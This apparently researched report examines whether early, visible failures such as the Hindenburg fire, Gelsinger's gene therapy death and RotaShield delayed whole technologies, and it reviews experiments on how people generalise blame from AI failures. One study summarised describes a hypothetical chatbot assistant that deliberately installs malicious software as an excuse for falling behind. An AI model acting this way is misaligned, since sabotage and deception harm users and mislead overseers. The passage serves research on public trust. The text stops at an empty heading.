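# Do early, highly visible failures set back a whole technology?

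## The claim and what counts as a setback

Companies, doctors and governments often use a new technology before anyone fully understands its faults, and some of those faults then hurt people in public view. Many people believe that the whole technology loses years of use after such an accident, which harms every developer, including those who had nothing to do with it. People have said this of airships, gene therapy and self-driving cars, and they now say it of artificial intelligence (AI).

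Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford University, made a widely repeated version of the claim in February 2026, when he compared AI with the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. He told the Guardian that airships were "a dead technology from that point on", and that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. According to Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, he reasoned that AI is very promising, that its makers have tested it less rigorously than one would like, and that the commercial pressure behind it is "unbearable". His examples were a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that brings down a major company. *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), a summary by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems and reports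 that he predicted some disaster of this kind will happen. He does not oppose AI. His Royal Society prize lecture that month, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), covered what systems like ChatGPT do well and how oddly they fail, and according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he stressed that it was not a critique of AI.

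Jennifer Doudna, the biochemist known for CRISPR gene editing, has made a similar claim about the past. She was a young researcher in another field when Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer, died in a 1999 trial of gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or altering genes in a patient's cells. In Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), she recalled that his death made the whole field "go away, mostly, for at least a decade". Scientists did not want the words "gene therapy" in their grant applications. Doudna was describing a long delay, whereas Wooldridge was predicting the death of a technology. She was recalling events in a neighbouring field and he was forecasting by analogy, so neither claim rests on a measurement.

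AI companies take the possibility seriously. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Whether early disasters set a technology back also matters in arguments about AI safety, because it affects how safety work (research, testing and safeguards meant to prevent harm from AI systems) changes the pace of AI. If an early disaster would hold AI back for years, preventing one also speeds adoption, which is welcome to those who want AI soon and awkward for those who want more time. If disasters cause little lasting delay, most of that side effect disappears.

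### Four premises

Spelled out, the claim has four parts:

1. The product reached people too early, before anyone understood its faults well.
2. Many people saw the harm.
3. They held it against the whole technology, and not only against one product or one firm.
4. The technology came into use later than it otherwise would have.

These are separate facts, and any one can be missing when the others are present. Telling them as a single story makes the first three seem like evidence for the last.

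The Hindenburg is a doubtful example of early release. Landymore calls it the airship industry's crowning achievement, and it regularly carried dozens of passengers across the Atlantic. People already knew that hydrogen burns. A mature product with a well-known hazard can still fail on film, turn people against the whole technology and, if Wooldridge is right, end that technology. In that case, the lesson for AI would be more about risks that people knowingly accept than about hurried releases.

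Harm can also stop a technology when few people hear about it. In 2010 drug companies were testing antibodies against nerve growth factor (NGF), a protein that makes pain nerves more sensitive, as a treatment for arthritis. According to *Lessons learned in translating pain knowledge into practice*, the early trials were very promising until reports that some patients' joints were deteriorating rapidly, with bone collapsing within a year. The US Food and Drug Administration treated this as a problem with the whole group of drugs and put the trials on hold until 2015. None of the drugs had been approved for human patients when *Role of imaging for eligibility and safety of a-NGF clinical trials* was published. We don't know how many people outside medicine heard of the episode, but they were surely a tiny fraction of those who saw the Hindenburg burn.

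Blame for RotaShield's failure may have stayed on that vaccine rather than spreading to vaccines in general. RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and the FDA approved it in August 1998. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next and blocks it, and the maker withdrew the vaccine that October. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* reports 101 confirmed cases by then and no deaths, and attributes doctors' continued trust in vaccine safety measures to the absence of deaths. That judgement is about doctors, and parents may have felt differently.

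*Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that new rotavirus vaccines still needed eight more years of research to reach licensing. Part of the delay came from the size of the trials needed to detect a rare side effect. It struck roughly one in every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants, and the trials before licensing had been too small to establish it. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, a trial must vaccinate about 14,000 infants at the higher rate and about 28,000 at the lower. Showing that the vaccine caused the cases takes even more infants, because some develop the condition without it. Makers of the later vaccines therefore had to run large safety trials before they could sell them, as *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* notes. The need to prove safety can delay a technology even when there is no backlash against it.

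Finally, a technology can spread even while people condemn it. Landymore links chatbots to delusions that have ended in suicide and murder. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes hostility to everything called AI. Students boo any mention of it at graduation ceremonies, activists have vandalised a research institute in Montréal, and several cities and at least one country have halted data centre construction. Much of this anger is about electricity, water and jobs rather than any single accident. The paper also describes an unprecedented worldwide expansion of data centres over the same period. AI might have spread even faster without the anger, but we can't tell that from the anger alone. The last premise can also fail if a rival would soon have replaced the technology anyway, as aeroplanes perhaps would have replaced airships.

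### The basic terms

A *technology class* is the set of all products that people group together as one technology, whoever makes them. All gene therapies form one class, for example, and all self-driving cars form another. The public decides these groupings, and engineers may find them crude. AI is the hardest case. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the term does not refer to a single well-defined set of objects. People switch between using it for methods, models, applications, data centres and imagined future machines, often without noticing, and protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. They conclude that a finding about one system does not automatically hold for another.

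This is sound as a point about engineering, but people can extend blame to other products with the same label. Someone frightened by a chatbot may refuse software that reads X-rays because both are called "AI", though the two have little in common. A loose label might therefore spread the damage from one failure to very different products. It might also limit the damage, since people who use many products under one name may learn to tell them apart.

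Labels also make setbacks harder to measure. If scientists in the 2000s kept the term "gene therapy" out of their grant applications, as Doudna remembers, some may have continued similar work under another name. A count of grants that mention gene therapy would then overstate the decline in such work.

An *early failure* is visible harm from a product that people used, or received in a trial, before anyone understood its faults well. Visibility matters because harm is common, and cases that nobody hears about cannot turn the public against a field. According to Distillations, US agencies found that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and that researchers had reported only 39 of these incidents as promptly as the rules required.

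*Adoption* is how widely people use a technology. *Capability progress* is improvement in what the technology can do, and it can continue while adoption stalls. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes more finely between invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on those methods) and adoption (the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product). It uses "diffusion" for the social process through which these decisions add up. Adoption in this report's broader sense is the result of that process.

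Narayanan and Kapoor argue that methods, applications and adoption move on different timescales. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly people and organisations change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. On their view, an accident could freeze the use of AI in hospitals or banks for years while laboratories kept improving their models. But customers fund some of the laboratories' research, so a long enough stall in adoption would probably slow that research too.

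A *setback* is a shortfall in research, investment or adoption compared with the level it would have reached without the failure. That level, the *counterfactual*, is unobserved, so analysts can only estimate it. If A(t) is actual adoption at time t and C(t) is the counterfactual, the setback is C(t) − A(t). A technology can suffer a setback while its use keeps rising, if use would have risen faster without the failure. A steep drop after an accident is not a setback if the same drop would have happened anyway.

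*Delay* is how much later adoption reaches a given level than it would have without the failure. Suppose 10% of hospitals use a hypothetical device in 2000, and the share would grow by 5 percentage points a year. An accident freezes it at 10% until 2003. If growth then resumes at the old pace, the device stays three years behind, reaching 25% in 2006 instead of 2003. If growth resumes at 10 points a year, the device reaches 20% two years late, 30% one year late and 40% on time. The length of a delay therefore has to be stated for a particular level of adoption. Doudna's decade has no specified endpoint. It could run until the grants came back, until trials recovered or until patients could get a treatment.

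A setback, as defined here, is not necessarily a mistake. If antibodies against NGF destroy some patients' joints, putting them on hold for years spared people that injury.

### What falls, and what becomes of the class

After an accident, research, investment, permission to operate (licences, permits, approval for trials) and use can all fall. They can also change separately, or even in opposite directions. When RotaShield left the market, American infants stopped receiving any rotavirus vaccine, but research went on for another eight years. An accident can also lead to new research, because somebody has to find the fault. With the antibodies against NGF, permission fell first, and the drugs had never been in ordinary use.

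Investment totals over long periods can hide temporary declines. Distillations reports that public and private ventures put billions of dollars into altering or replacing faulty genes in the 20 years after Gelsinger's death. Investment could have fallen sharply in the first ten years and then recovered, or never fallen at all, and still have reached that total.

The class can then go one of three ways. It may arrive late, as rotavirus vaccines did. Developers may abandon it, as Wooldridge believes happened to airships, though a later revival would turn the abandonment into a delay. Or the class may change direction. Gene therapy uses *vectors*, usually modified viruses, to carry a gene into a patient's cells. After the 1999 trial, its leader, James Wilson, stopped trying to make the more efficient vectors safer and worked instead on improving the efficiency of safer ones. In May 2019 the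 FDA approved a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a lethal disease of infants, that uses a virus from the safer family. The antibodies against NGF moved into veterinary medicine, where the European Medicines Agency has approved them for painful arthritis in dogs.

A setback is harder to measure when a technology changes direction. The accident looks like the end of the technology if we follow only the original vector, but like a delay if we follow gene therapy as a whole. Counting the years of delay also ignores that the redirected technology may be better than the one that would have existed without the accident.

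A setback to a whole class of technology is different from a setback to one organisation. In January 2000 the FDA suspended human research at the University of Pennsylvania institute that had run Gelsinger's trial, and the university eventually shut the programme down. That was a severe setback for the institution, but Doudna's claim covers laboratories that had never treated Gelsinger, so the closure is not evidence for it.

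*Spillover* is the effect of one product's failure on other products in its class. It can hurt them, if customers come to distrust every maker, or help them, if customers leave the failed firm for its competitors. If competitors gain all the business the failed firm loses, the class suffers no setback, even if the firm is ruined. RotaShield is at the other extreme, because no rival vaccine was on the American market to take its place.

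AI firms may be linked by more than a shared name. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece by Bhardwaj from October 2026, calls the largest of them "hostages of one another". Bhardwaj argues that when one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and that when one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take it as permission. This influence operates before any accident, and it makes an accident more likely at every firm that follows.

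## How to tell a setback from a slowdown that was coming anyway

Growth in a technology can stop soon after an accident for many reasons other than the accident, although people naturally blame the accident. Some of those other reasons also make accidents more likely.

Sometimes a technology slows down because engineers have reached a problem they can't yet solve. An accident may then be a symptom of the same problem, and progress would have stalled even without it. In that case, we should expect technical progress to be slow before the accident and to stay slow afterwards, even in countries where few people heard about it.

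The effect of an accident is harder to separate from the effect of hype. In a boom, investors put in more money than the results justify, and firms release products with too little testing, which makes an accident more likely. Investment will also fall once the results disappoint, whether or not anyone gets hurt. An accident near the peak of a boom is therefore likely to come shortly before a decline, even if it doesn't contribute to it.

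A recession or a stock market crash can cut funding for every young technology at once. Fields that had no accident then shrink too, so an accident can explain only how much further its own field fell. If a better substitute has arrived, customers switch to it even if they never worried about safety, and they don't return after engineers fix the fault.

An accident can also bring forward a decline that was already coming. If a bubble would have burst in December and an accident bursts it in March, the accident caused the fall in March, but the technology lost only nine months of growth because of it.

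### One set of data, two delays

The estimated size of a setback depends heavily on what would have happened without the accident, as an invented example shows. The number of clinical trials of a technology has been growing by 20% a year and stands at 100 when an accident happens. It drops at once to 90, stays there for three years and then grows by 20% a year again. The last two columns show two possible histories without the accident.

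| Years after the accident | Actual activity | If growth would have continued | If three flat years were coming anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 144 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 173 | 100 |
| 4 | 108 | 207 | 120 |
| 5 | 130 | 249 | 144 |
| 6 | 156 | 299 | 173 |

Let d be the delay in years. If growth would have continued, then from year three onwards

90 × 1.2^(t − 3) = 100 × 1.2^(t − d)

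and so d = 3 − ln(0.9)/ln(1.2), or about 3.6 years. Three of those years come from the flat period. The other 0.6 is the time that growth of 20% a year needs to make up a 10% drop.

If the three flat years were coming anyway, the accident accounts only for the drop, and the delay is −ln(0.9)/ln(1.2), or about 0.6 years. That is a sixth of the other delay, although the accident and all the recorded numbers are the same in both cases. If growth would have slowed to 10% a year for those three years, the delay falls in between, at about 2.1 years.

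The disagreement is about what would have happened without the failure, so counting the trials more carefully would not settle which answer is right. That requires evidence from outside the series, and researchers have three common ways of bringing it in.

### Estimating the missing history

A *before-and-after comparison* extends the earlier trend and treats any departure from it as the effect of the accident. This is valid only if nothing else would have changed the trend. Abadie (2020), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, considers the method effective for large effects that appear quickly, but much less reliable over the medium and long term, when other shocks have had time to occur. It could therefore give good evidence that trials fell by 10% in the month after an accident, but using it to show that the accident delayed a technology by a decade means assuming that the earlier trend would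 otherwise have continued for ten years.

*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison group. Researchers take the change in the technology that had the accident and subtract the change over the same period in a similar technology that had none. For gene therapy, the comparison might be patents on antibodies. In the invented example, activity falls by 10 between the accident and year three. If a comparison technology stayed flat at 50 over those years, the estimated effect is −10. The leveling-off isn't counted as an effect of the accident because it happened in both technologies.

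The method relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the accident had not happened. Researchers can't test this directly because they can't observe what would have happened without the accident. They usually check whether the groups changed in parallel beforehand, but *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) points out that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold.

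An example from labour economics shows how an earlier difference can be mistaken for the effect of an event. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, compared 584 US counties in states that first raised their minimum wage above the federal level in 2007 with 1,377 counties in states that had not. The rise appeared to reduce teen employment by 2.77%. But the same comparison gave a fall of 3.9% for 2006, before the rise. Adjusting for differences such as population and poverty hardly changed the 2006 figure. If whatever caused that earlier fall persisted into 2007, it was large enough to account for the whole apparent effect.

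Wang and colleagues also work out when a hidden factor biases the estimate. The factor has to influence both which group is affected and how that group would have developed anyway, and these two influences have to be related. Hype could easily meet these conditions, since it makes both accidents and a later decline more likely. Comparing the technology with one that was never hyped would do little to remove that bias.

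Percentage growth makes the comparison harder still. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. Suppose the comparison technology grew by 20% a year, from 50 trials to 86.4 in year three, while the accident-hit one fell from 100 to 90. If both would have added the same number of trials without the accident, the second would have reached 136.4. If both would have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 172.8. With growth of 20% a year afterwards, the delay is about 2.3 years under the first assumption and 3.6 under the second. The percentage assumption is usually more sensible for a young technology, but the researcher has to defend that judgement.

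Researchers use *synthetic control* when no single unaffected case is a good enough comparison. They build a weighted average of several unaffected cases, choosing weights that make the average match the affected case before the event. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The average's later path is then an estimate of what would have happened without the event. Abadie illustrates the method with German reunification in 1990. The synthetic West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. It followed West German income per head closely until 1990, after which actual income fell below it. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if reunification had happened in 1980, the gap still opened only around 1990, which makes the result more believable.

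For technologies, the demands of this method are hard to meet:

- The comparison technologies must not feel the accident themselves. The most similar ones make the best match, but they are also the likeliest to share the blame. If the accident hurts them too, the estimate is too small, and if they gain the money that leaves the damaged field, it is too large.
- There must be a long record before the accident, and a new technology rarely has one.
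- A weighted average can't grow faster than its fastest member. If the accident hit the fastest-growing technology of its time, no mixture will match its growth.
- Chance is hard to rule out with few comparisons. Researchers pretend that each comparison case had the accident and see whether the real one stands out. With nine comparisons, even the most extreme result possible has a p-value of 0.1.

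A close match before the event is less reassuring than it looks. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, ran simulations based on data from Alaska and found that technical choices many users think harmless can change the answer. For example, two popular software packages weight the predictors differently by default. How closely each version matched the data before the event was not a sound guide to which one to trust.

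### The accidents that people forget

All three methods start with an accident that somebody chose to study, and that choice can introduce *selection bias* even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose 40 technologies have serious accidents, after which 10 decline and 30 keep growing. People remember nine of the accidents that preceded a decline, because they seem to explain it, but only three of the others. Nine of the twelve remembered accidents, or 75%, preceded a decline, although the true share is 25%.

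In *The Hindenburg Disaster*, the aviation historian Dan Grossman lists ten airships that crashed before the Hindenburg first flew in March 1936, from the LZ-4 to the American naval airship Macon. The loss of the Akron killed 73 people and that of the British R-101 killed 48, compared with 36 deaths in the Hindenburg fire. The public still greeted the Hindenburg with enthusiasm when it began flying, so anyone who had predicted the end of the airship after any of the ten earlier crashes would have been wrong.

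People remember the Hindenburg partly because it was filmed. Newsreel cameras were running when it burned at Lakehurst naval air station, whereas the airships Akron and R-101 crashed at sea and at night, respectively. Tom Crouch, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told Smithsonian magazine for *What Really Felled the Hindenburg?* (2017) that people alive that day remember where they were.

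By 1937 Germany was almost the only country flying rigid airships, the large kind with a metal frame, according to the opening post of a forum thread, *The Hindenburgh doesn't burst into flames*. Earlier crashes that are now forgotten, such as those of the Akron and the R-101, may have helped drive the other countries out. If they did, the Hindenburg gets the blame for a decline they helped start.

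To avoid this bias, researchers can choose accidents by a rule that ignores what happened next, such as counting every accident in an industry that killed more than a certain number of people. The list would then include both nuclear accidents and the fatal 1950s crashes of the Comet, a jet airliner, even though jets later took over long-distance travel.

### What ended the passenger airship

None of the three designs works well for the Hindenburg. The airship industry was tiny and almost all of it was in one country. The obvious comparison, the long-distance aeroplane, competed with the airship, so each passenger who switched would lower the figures for one and raise them for the other. The best we can do is look at how airship travel was doing before the fire and what else happened afterwards.

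Before the Hindenburg fire, the airship business was small but growing. Hugo Eckener, the head of the Zeppelin company, reported on the ship's ten North Atlantic trips of 1936 in a paper for American engineers, *The Airship and Its Place in Modern Transportation* (1937). He argued that running costs were relatively low, though he was not a neutral judge. The operators announced 18 round trips for 1937. Grossman writes that commercial zeppelins had carried tens of thousands of passengers on more than 2,000 flights over three decades without injuring any of them.

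The crossing took about three days, and no passenger aeroplane of the time could fly it nonstop. Passengers paid a lot for the speed. Time's *Transport*, a 1936 article, gives the one-way fare as $400. A man who flew that summer recalled in Smithsonian magazine that his ticket cost £80, twice the price of a second-class berth on the liner Normandie.

Bookings for two crossings in May 1937 are weak evidence of whether the Hindenburg's business was dying or healthy. The last flight carried only 36 passengers, and the ship had room for 72. But the operators had recently enlarged it, and 36 passengers would have filled nearly three quarters of the 50 berths it had when it entered service. Flying Clouds China Clippers (2016), an aviation history blog, reports that the return flight was fully booked because it was to take passengers to Britain for the coronation of George VI.

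The aeroplane was the bigger threat to the airship. In November 1935, three months before the Hindenburg first flew, Pan American Airways sent its M-130 flying boat, the China Clipper, on the first scheduled flight across the Pacific. Grossman notes that the 2,400-mile leg from San Francisco to Honolulu was longer than a North Atlantic crossing required. In his account, only politics kept Pan American off the Atlantic route, because Britain refused landing rights until it had a comparable aircraft of its own. He concludes that the airship was obsolete before the Hindenburg flew. That may be too strong, since an aircraft that could fly the distance couldn't necessarily carry enough paying passengers. But according to the forum thread, Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939, so the airship had at most a couple of years left without competition.

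The Hindenburg was filled with flammable hydrogen because the United States, which had almost all the world's helium, would not export it. Takshashila Institution's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025) dates the ban to 1927, years before the Nazis took power.

The fire at first made American officials more willing to help. Nineteen days later, President Roosevelt sent Congress a recommendation from five cabinet members, including Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, to sell helium for commercial airships, partly to protect passengers' lives. Roosevelt called this "a sound national policy" in *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export* (1937). A German steamer took containers for the gas to Texas that September, and in February 1938 the Zeppelin company received an export licence, according to *EXPORT OF HELIUM* (1938), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion.

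The United States never shipped the helium. The two sides could not agree on a contract that ruled out military use, and in March 1938 Germany annexed Austria. The law required all six members of a government board to agree, and Ickes now refused, although the other five were in favour. The heads of the US Army and Navy told Roosevelt that the gas had no military importance, according to the Evening Star's *HELIUM BAN* (1938), which attributed the refusal mainly to domestic politics. Eckener called the refusal "the death sentence of commercial lighter-than-air craft", the same newspaper's *HELIUM GAS* (1938) reported. The Hindenburg's sister ship, LZ-130, flew on hydrogen from September 1938 but never carried paying passengers, and the German authorities scrapped it in 1940.

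This history contradicts part of Michael Wooldridge's claim, quoted by Landymore, that the fire "destroyed global interest in airships". A full year after the fire, the company still wanted to fly passengers, most of the American board was willing to supply helium, and American investors hoped that LZ-130 would revive an American airship industry. At that point, Eckener named the refusal of helium as the fatal blow.

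Yet the American refusal to supply helium stopped passenger flights only because of the fire. Before May 1937 passengers were willing to fly on hydrogen, and the company did not need American permission to obtain it. Afterwards Eckener would not carry passengers on hydrogen. The Spectator's *For Military Purposes* (1938) said that Germany's demand for helium "arose out of the destruction" of the Hindenburg. Without the fire, a hydrogen service would probably have continued into 1938. Even after the fire, LZ-130 could probably have carried passengers by the end of that year if it had received American helium. It took both the fire and the refusal to stop the flights, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the blame.

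The best argument that the fire was decisive is that it came in the few years when airships could have become established outside Germany. The operators were nearly doubling their scheduled flights, a second ship was under construction, and no airline was yet carrying passengers across the North Atlantic by aeroplane. Two or three more safe seasons might have persuaded American investors to build their own ships. An American fleet would have had helium, and a German defeat would not have grounded it. On this view, the chance had gone by the time the war ended.

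This is possible, but a lot would have had to go right. The United States had helium and still lost the Akron and the Macon, so helium did not solve the airship's other problems. American investors would also have had to fund a slow, expensive ship just as Pan American was about to start flying the route.

A more modest estimate seems better supported. Suppose the Hindenburg had kept to 18 round trips a year until war began in September 1939, which would surely have ended a German service to New Jersey. In that case, the fire ended the service 28 months early and prevented about 45 round trips, or some 6,500 passenger crossings if every berth had been full. Flights by LZ-130 would have made the loss larger, but worsening relations between Germany and the United States might also have closed Lakehurst to German airships before the war, which would make it smaller. The fire explains why passenger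 flights stopped in May 1937 rather than a year or two later, but it explains much less of why they did not return in the 1940s and 1950s, when aeroplanes could do the same job faster.

Even this applies only to large passenger airships. The US military used blimps, which have no rigid frame, for coastal patrols during the war, and *Will she be queen of the sky?*, a wartime magazine article, put their number in the hundreds. More airships were flying a few years after the fire than before it.

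## Why people judge a whole technology by one failure

The more likely two products are to share the fault that made one fail, the more reason there is to distrust the other. The Hindenburg fire was a good reason to avoid its sister ship, LZ-130, which also flew on hydrogen, but not to fear American blimps, which flew on helium.

### When one failure is good evidence

Suppose there is a 20% chance that all products in a new technology class share a hidden fault. Each product fails 50% of the time if they do and 5% of the time if they don't. Before anyone has tried one, the expected failure rate is

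0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

or 14%. Then the first product fails. A failure is ten times as likely if the shared fault exists, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it exists rises from 20% to 0.10/0.14, or about 71%. The expected failure rate of the next product, even one from a different maker, becomes

0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.05 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Customers who now refuse that product are reasoning well, even if it turns out to be sound.

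If safe use has already cut the chance of a shared fault to 2%, the same failure raises the expected failure rate only from about 6% to 13%, which is one reason early failures weigh more. In this example, four products in a row without a failure are enough to cut the chance of a shared fault from 20% to just under 2%.

An early failure can cause a lasting setback even if nobody reasons badly, because it can stop people from using the products that would show the technology is safe. Suppose customers refuse anything with an expected failure rate above 25%. One failure and four safe products leave the expected rate at about 12% in either order, provided all five are used. Customers keep using the technology if the failure comes last, but if it comes first, the expected rate rises above 25% and they stop before the safe products can bring it back down. The setback then lasts unless trials or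 bolder customers supply the missing evidence.

AI products may share faults because many run on the same few underlying models and can inherit their defects. Separately developed models also make similar mistakes. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When they got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes research on commercial models which found that some people get a bad result from every model on the market.

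### Machines compared with people

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people generalise more from a machine's failure than from a person's, using 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman whose home care the state of Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to miscalculate, and the second group rated a person doing that job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

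That gap is 0.36 standard deviations, which is modest. If we picked one reader from each group at random, there would be about a 60% chance that the one who had read about the algorithm was more pessimistic. The gap was almost the same in a sample matched to the US population (0.35) and among people with a background in computing or high tech (0.34). Across the studies, the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.99 and was largest for a story about police work to prevent child abuse.

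People seem to generalize less from a failure when a company is blamed than when an algorithm is. In another of the studies, 299 people read about the same benefits error, attributed to an algorithm, a person or a brand. They rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail, and the average was 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Naming the contractor in a news report might therefore harm the technology less than attributing the error to "an algorithm".

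A weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure. Without a group that didn't, we can't tell how much of the gap was there beforehand, because people may already expect algorithms to be worse at such work. In some studies, the researchers told all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations are wrong, and the gap remained. But that figure doesn't separate algorithms' errors from people's.

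The paper's subtitle says that people "overgeneralize". Longoni and colleagues argue that government agencies' systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies buy them from various contractors or build their own. That is plausible for benefits software, but the studies had no correct answer to compare people's guesses with. Participants generalised more from machines than from people, which could mean that they generalised too much from machines or too little from people.

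Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, included a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing. In their first experiment, 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its work. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally. In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans instead.

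| Assistant in the story | Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human | Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AI named Ezal | AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Human named Ezal | Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, blame spread to both chatbots and humans, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the second, blame spread to AIs but not to humans. That difference was significant but small, accounting for about 4% of the variation not explained by other factors.

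The "double standard" refers to how far opinions moved. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. The double standard may also be fair, because people know far less about AIs than about humans. Adults have met thousands of people, so one bad assistant is almost no evidence about humanity, just as one failure is weak evidence about a product class with a long record. Most of the asymmetry disappeared when the comparison was between two narrow groups, chatbot assistants and human assistants. But Manoli and colleagues changed several things at once between the experiments, so we can't be sure which of them mattered.

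*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four more experiments, each in a different setting. In all of them, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. Based on the three papers, blame probably spreads more easily among AI products than among people who do the same job, but the size of the difference depends a lot on the comparison.

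### Why AI products seem alike

Longoni and colleagues explain their result with an old finding from social psychology that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a study of 502 people, participants rated how similar algorithms were to one another at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people who did the same work. Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. However, participants rated similarity after predicting failure, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

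A further study, with 403 people, is better evidence because the researchers directly changed how similar the algorithms seemed. They told some participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the expected failure of the next algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. The response is reasonable because products with little in common are less likely to share a fault. If people make a mistake, it is probably in how similar they assume the products are, not in how they reason from that assumption.

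Human oversight had a similar effect. In a study of 304 people, the rating was 5.39 for a second algorithm working alone and 4.30 for one that only assisted a person, who made the final decision. But the algorithm that failed in the story had no human check, so participants had a good reason to expect fewer errors from the supervised one. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people value oversight than that oversight stops blame from spreading.

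People who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised from one failure as much as those who scored badly. People who were uncomfortable with new technology generalised more.

Dai and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. After bad advice, people normally lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human adviser. Berger and others found in 2021 that this doesn't happen if the algorithm can learn, according to Longoni and colleagues.

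The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people judge products together because they look alike, developers should explain how their own product differs from the one that failed. If people think that AI can't learn, developers should show that they have fixed the fault. Either message may work less well outside an experiment, where it comes from a company trying to sell its product.

Marketing can also make products look more alike. In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) argue that a scandal spreads when people easily connect one firm with another and think the fault is typical of the category. Firms that advertise themselves as "GenAI-driven" make that connection easier. They gain from the label while AI is popular, but share the blame when another firm's system fails.

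### Algorithm aversion

Research on this subject draws heavily on *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which named people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. The paper reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done. Beforehand, one group saw a statistical model make 15 predictions and learned the true results, another made their own predictions and got the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

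In every study, the model forecast more accurately than the human. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

Later research found that people's attitudes toward algorithms depend on the task. According to the review by Longoni and colleagues, people tend to prefer algorithms for numerical estimates and to avoid them for matters of taste or for anything they consider unique to themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues studied trust in the same algorithm that had made the mistakes, so their findings may not apply to algorithms as a class. For example, a driver who stops using one navigation app after a wrong turn may switch to another instead of giving up navigation apps altogether.

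People are also often less angry at machines than at other people. In an experiment with 250 participants, reported in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was mild or severe. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged experts who worked with AI support. When the expert made an error, trust in the expert fell, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two changes differed.

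These results are compatible with Longoni's, because a failure can make people angry without making them expect more failures. Someone can be angrier at a careless clerk than at faulty software and still expect the next clerk, unlike the next program, to do better. Public outrage may therefore be a poor guide to how far distrust has spread.

### From opinions to use

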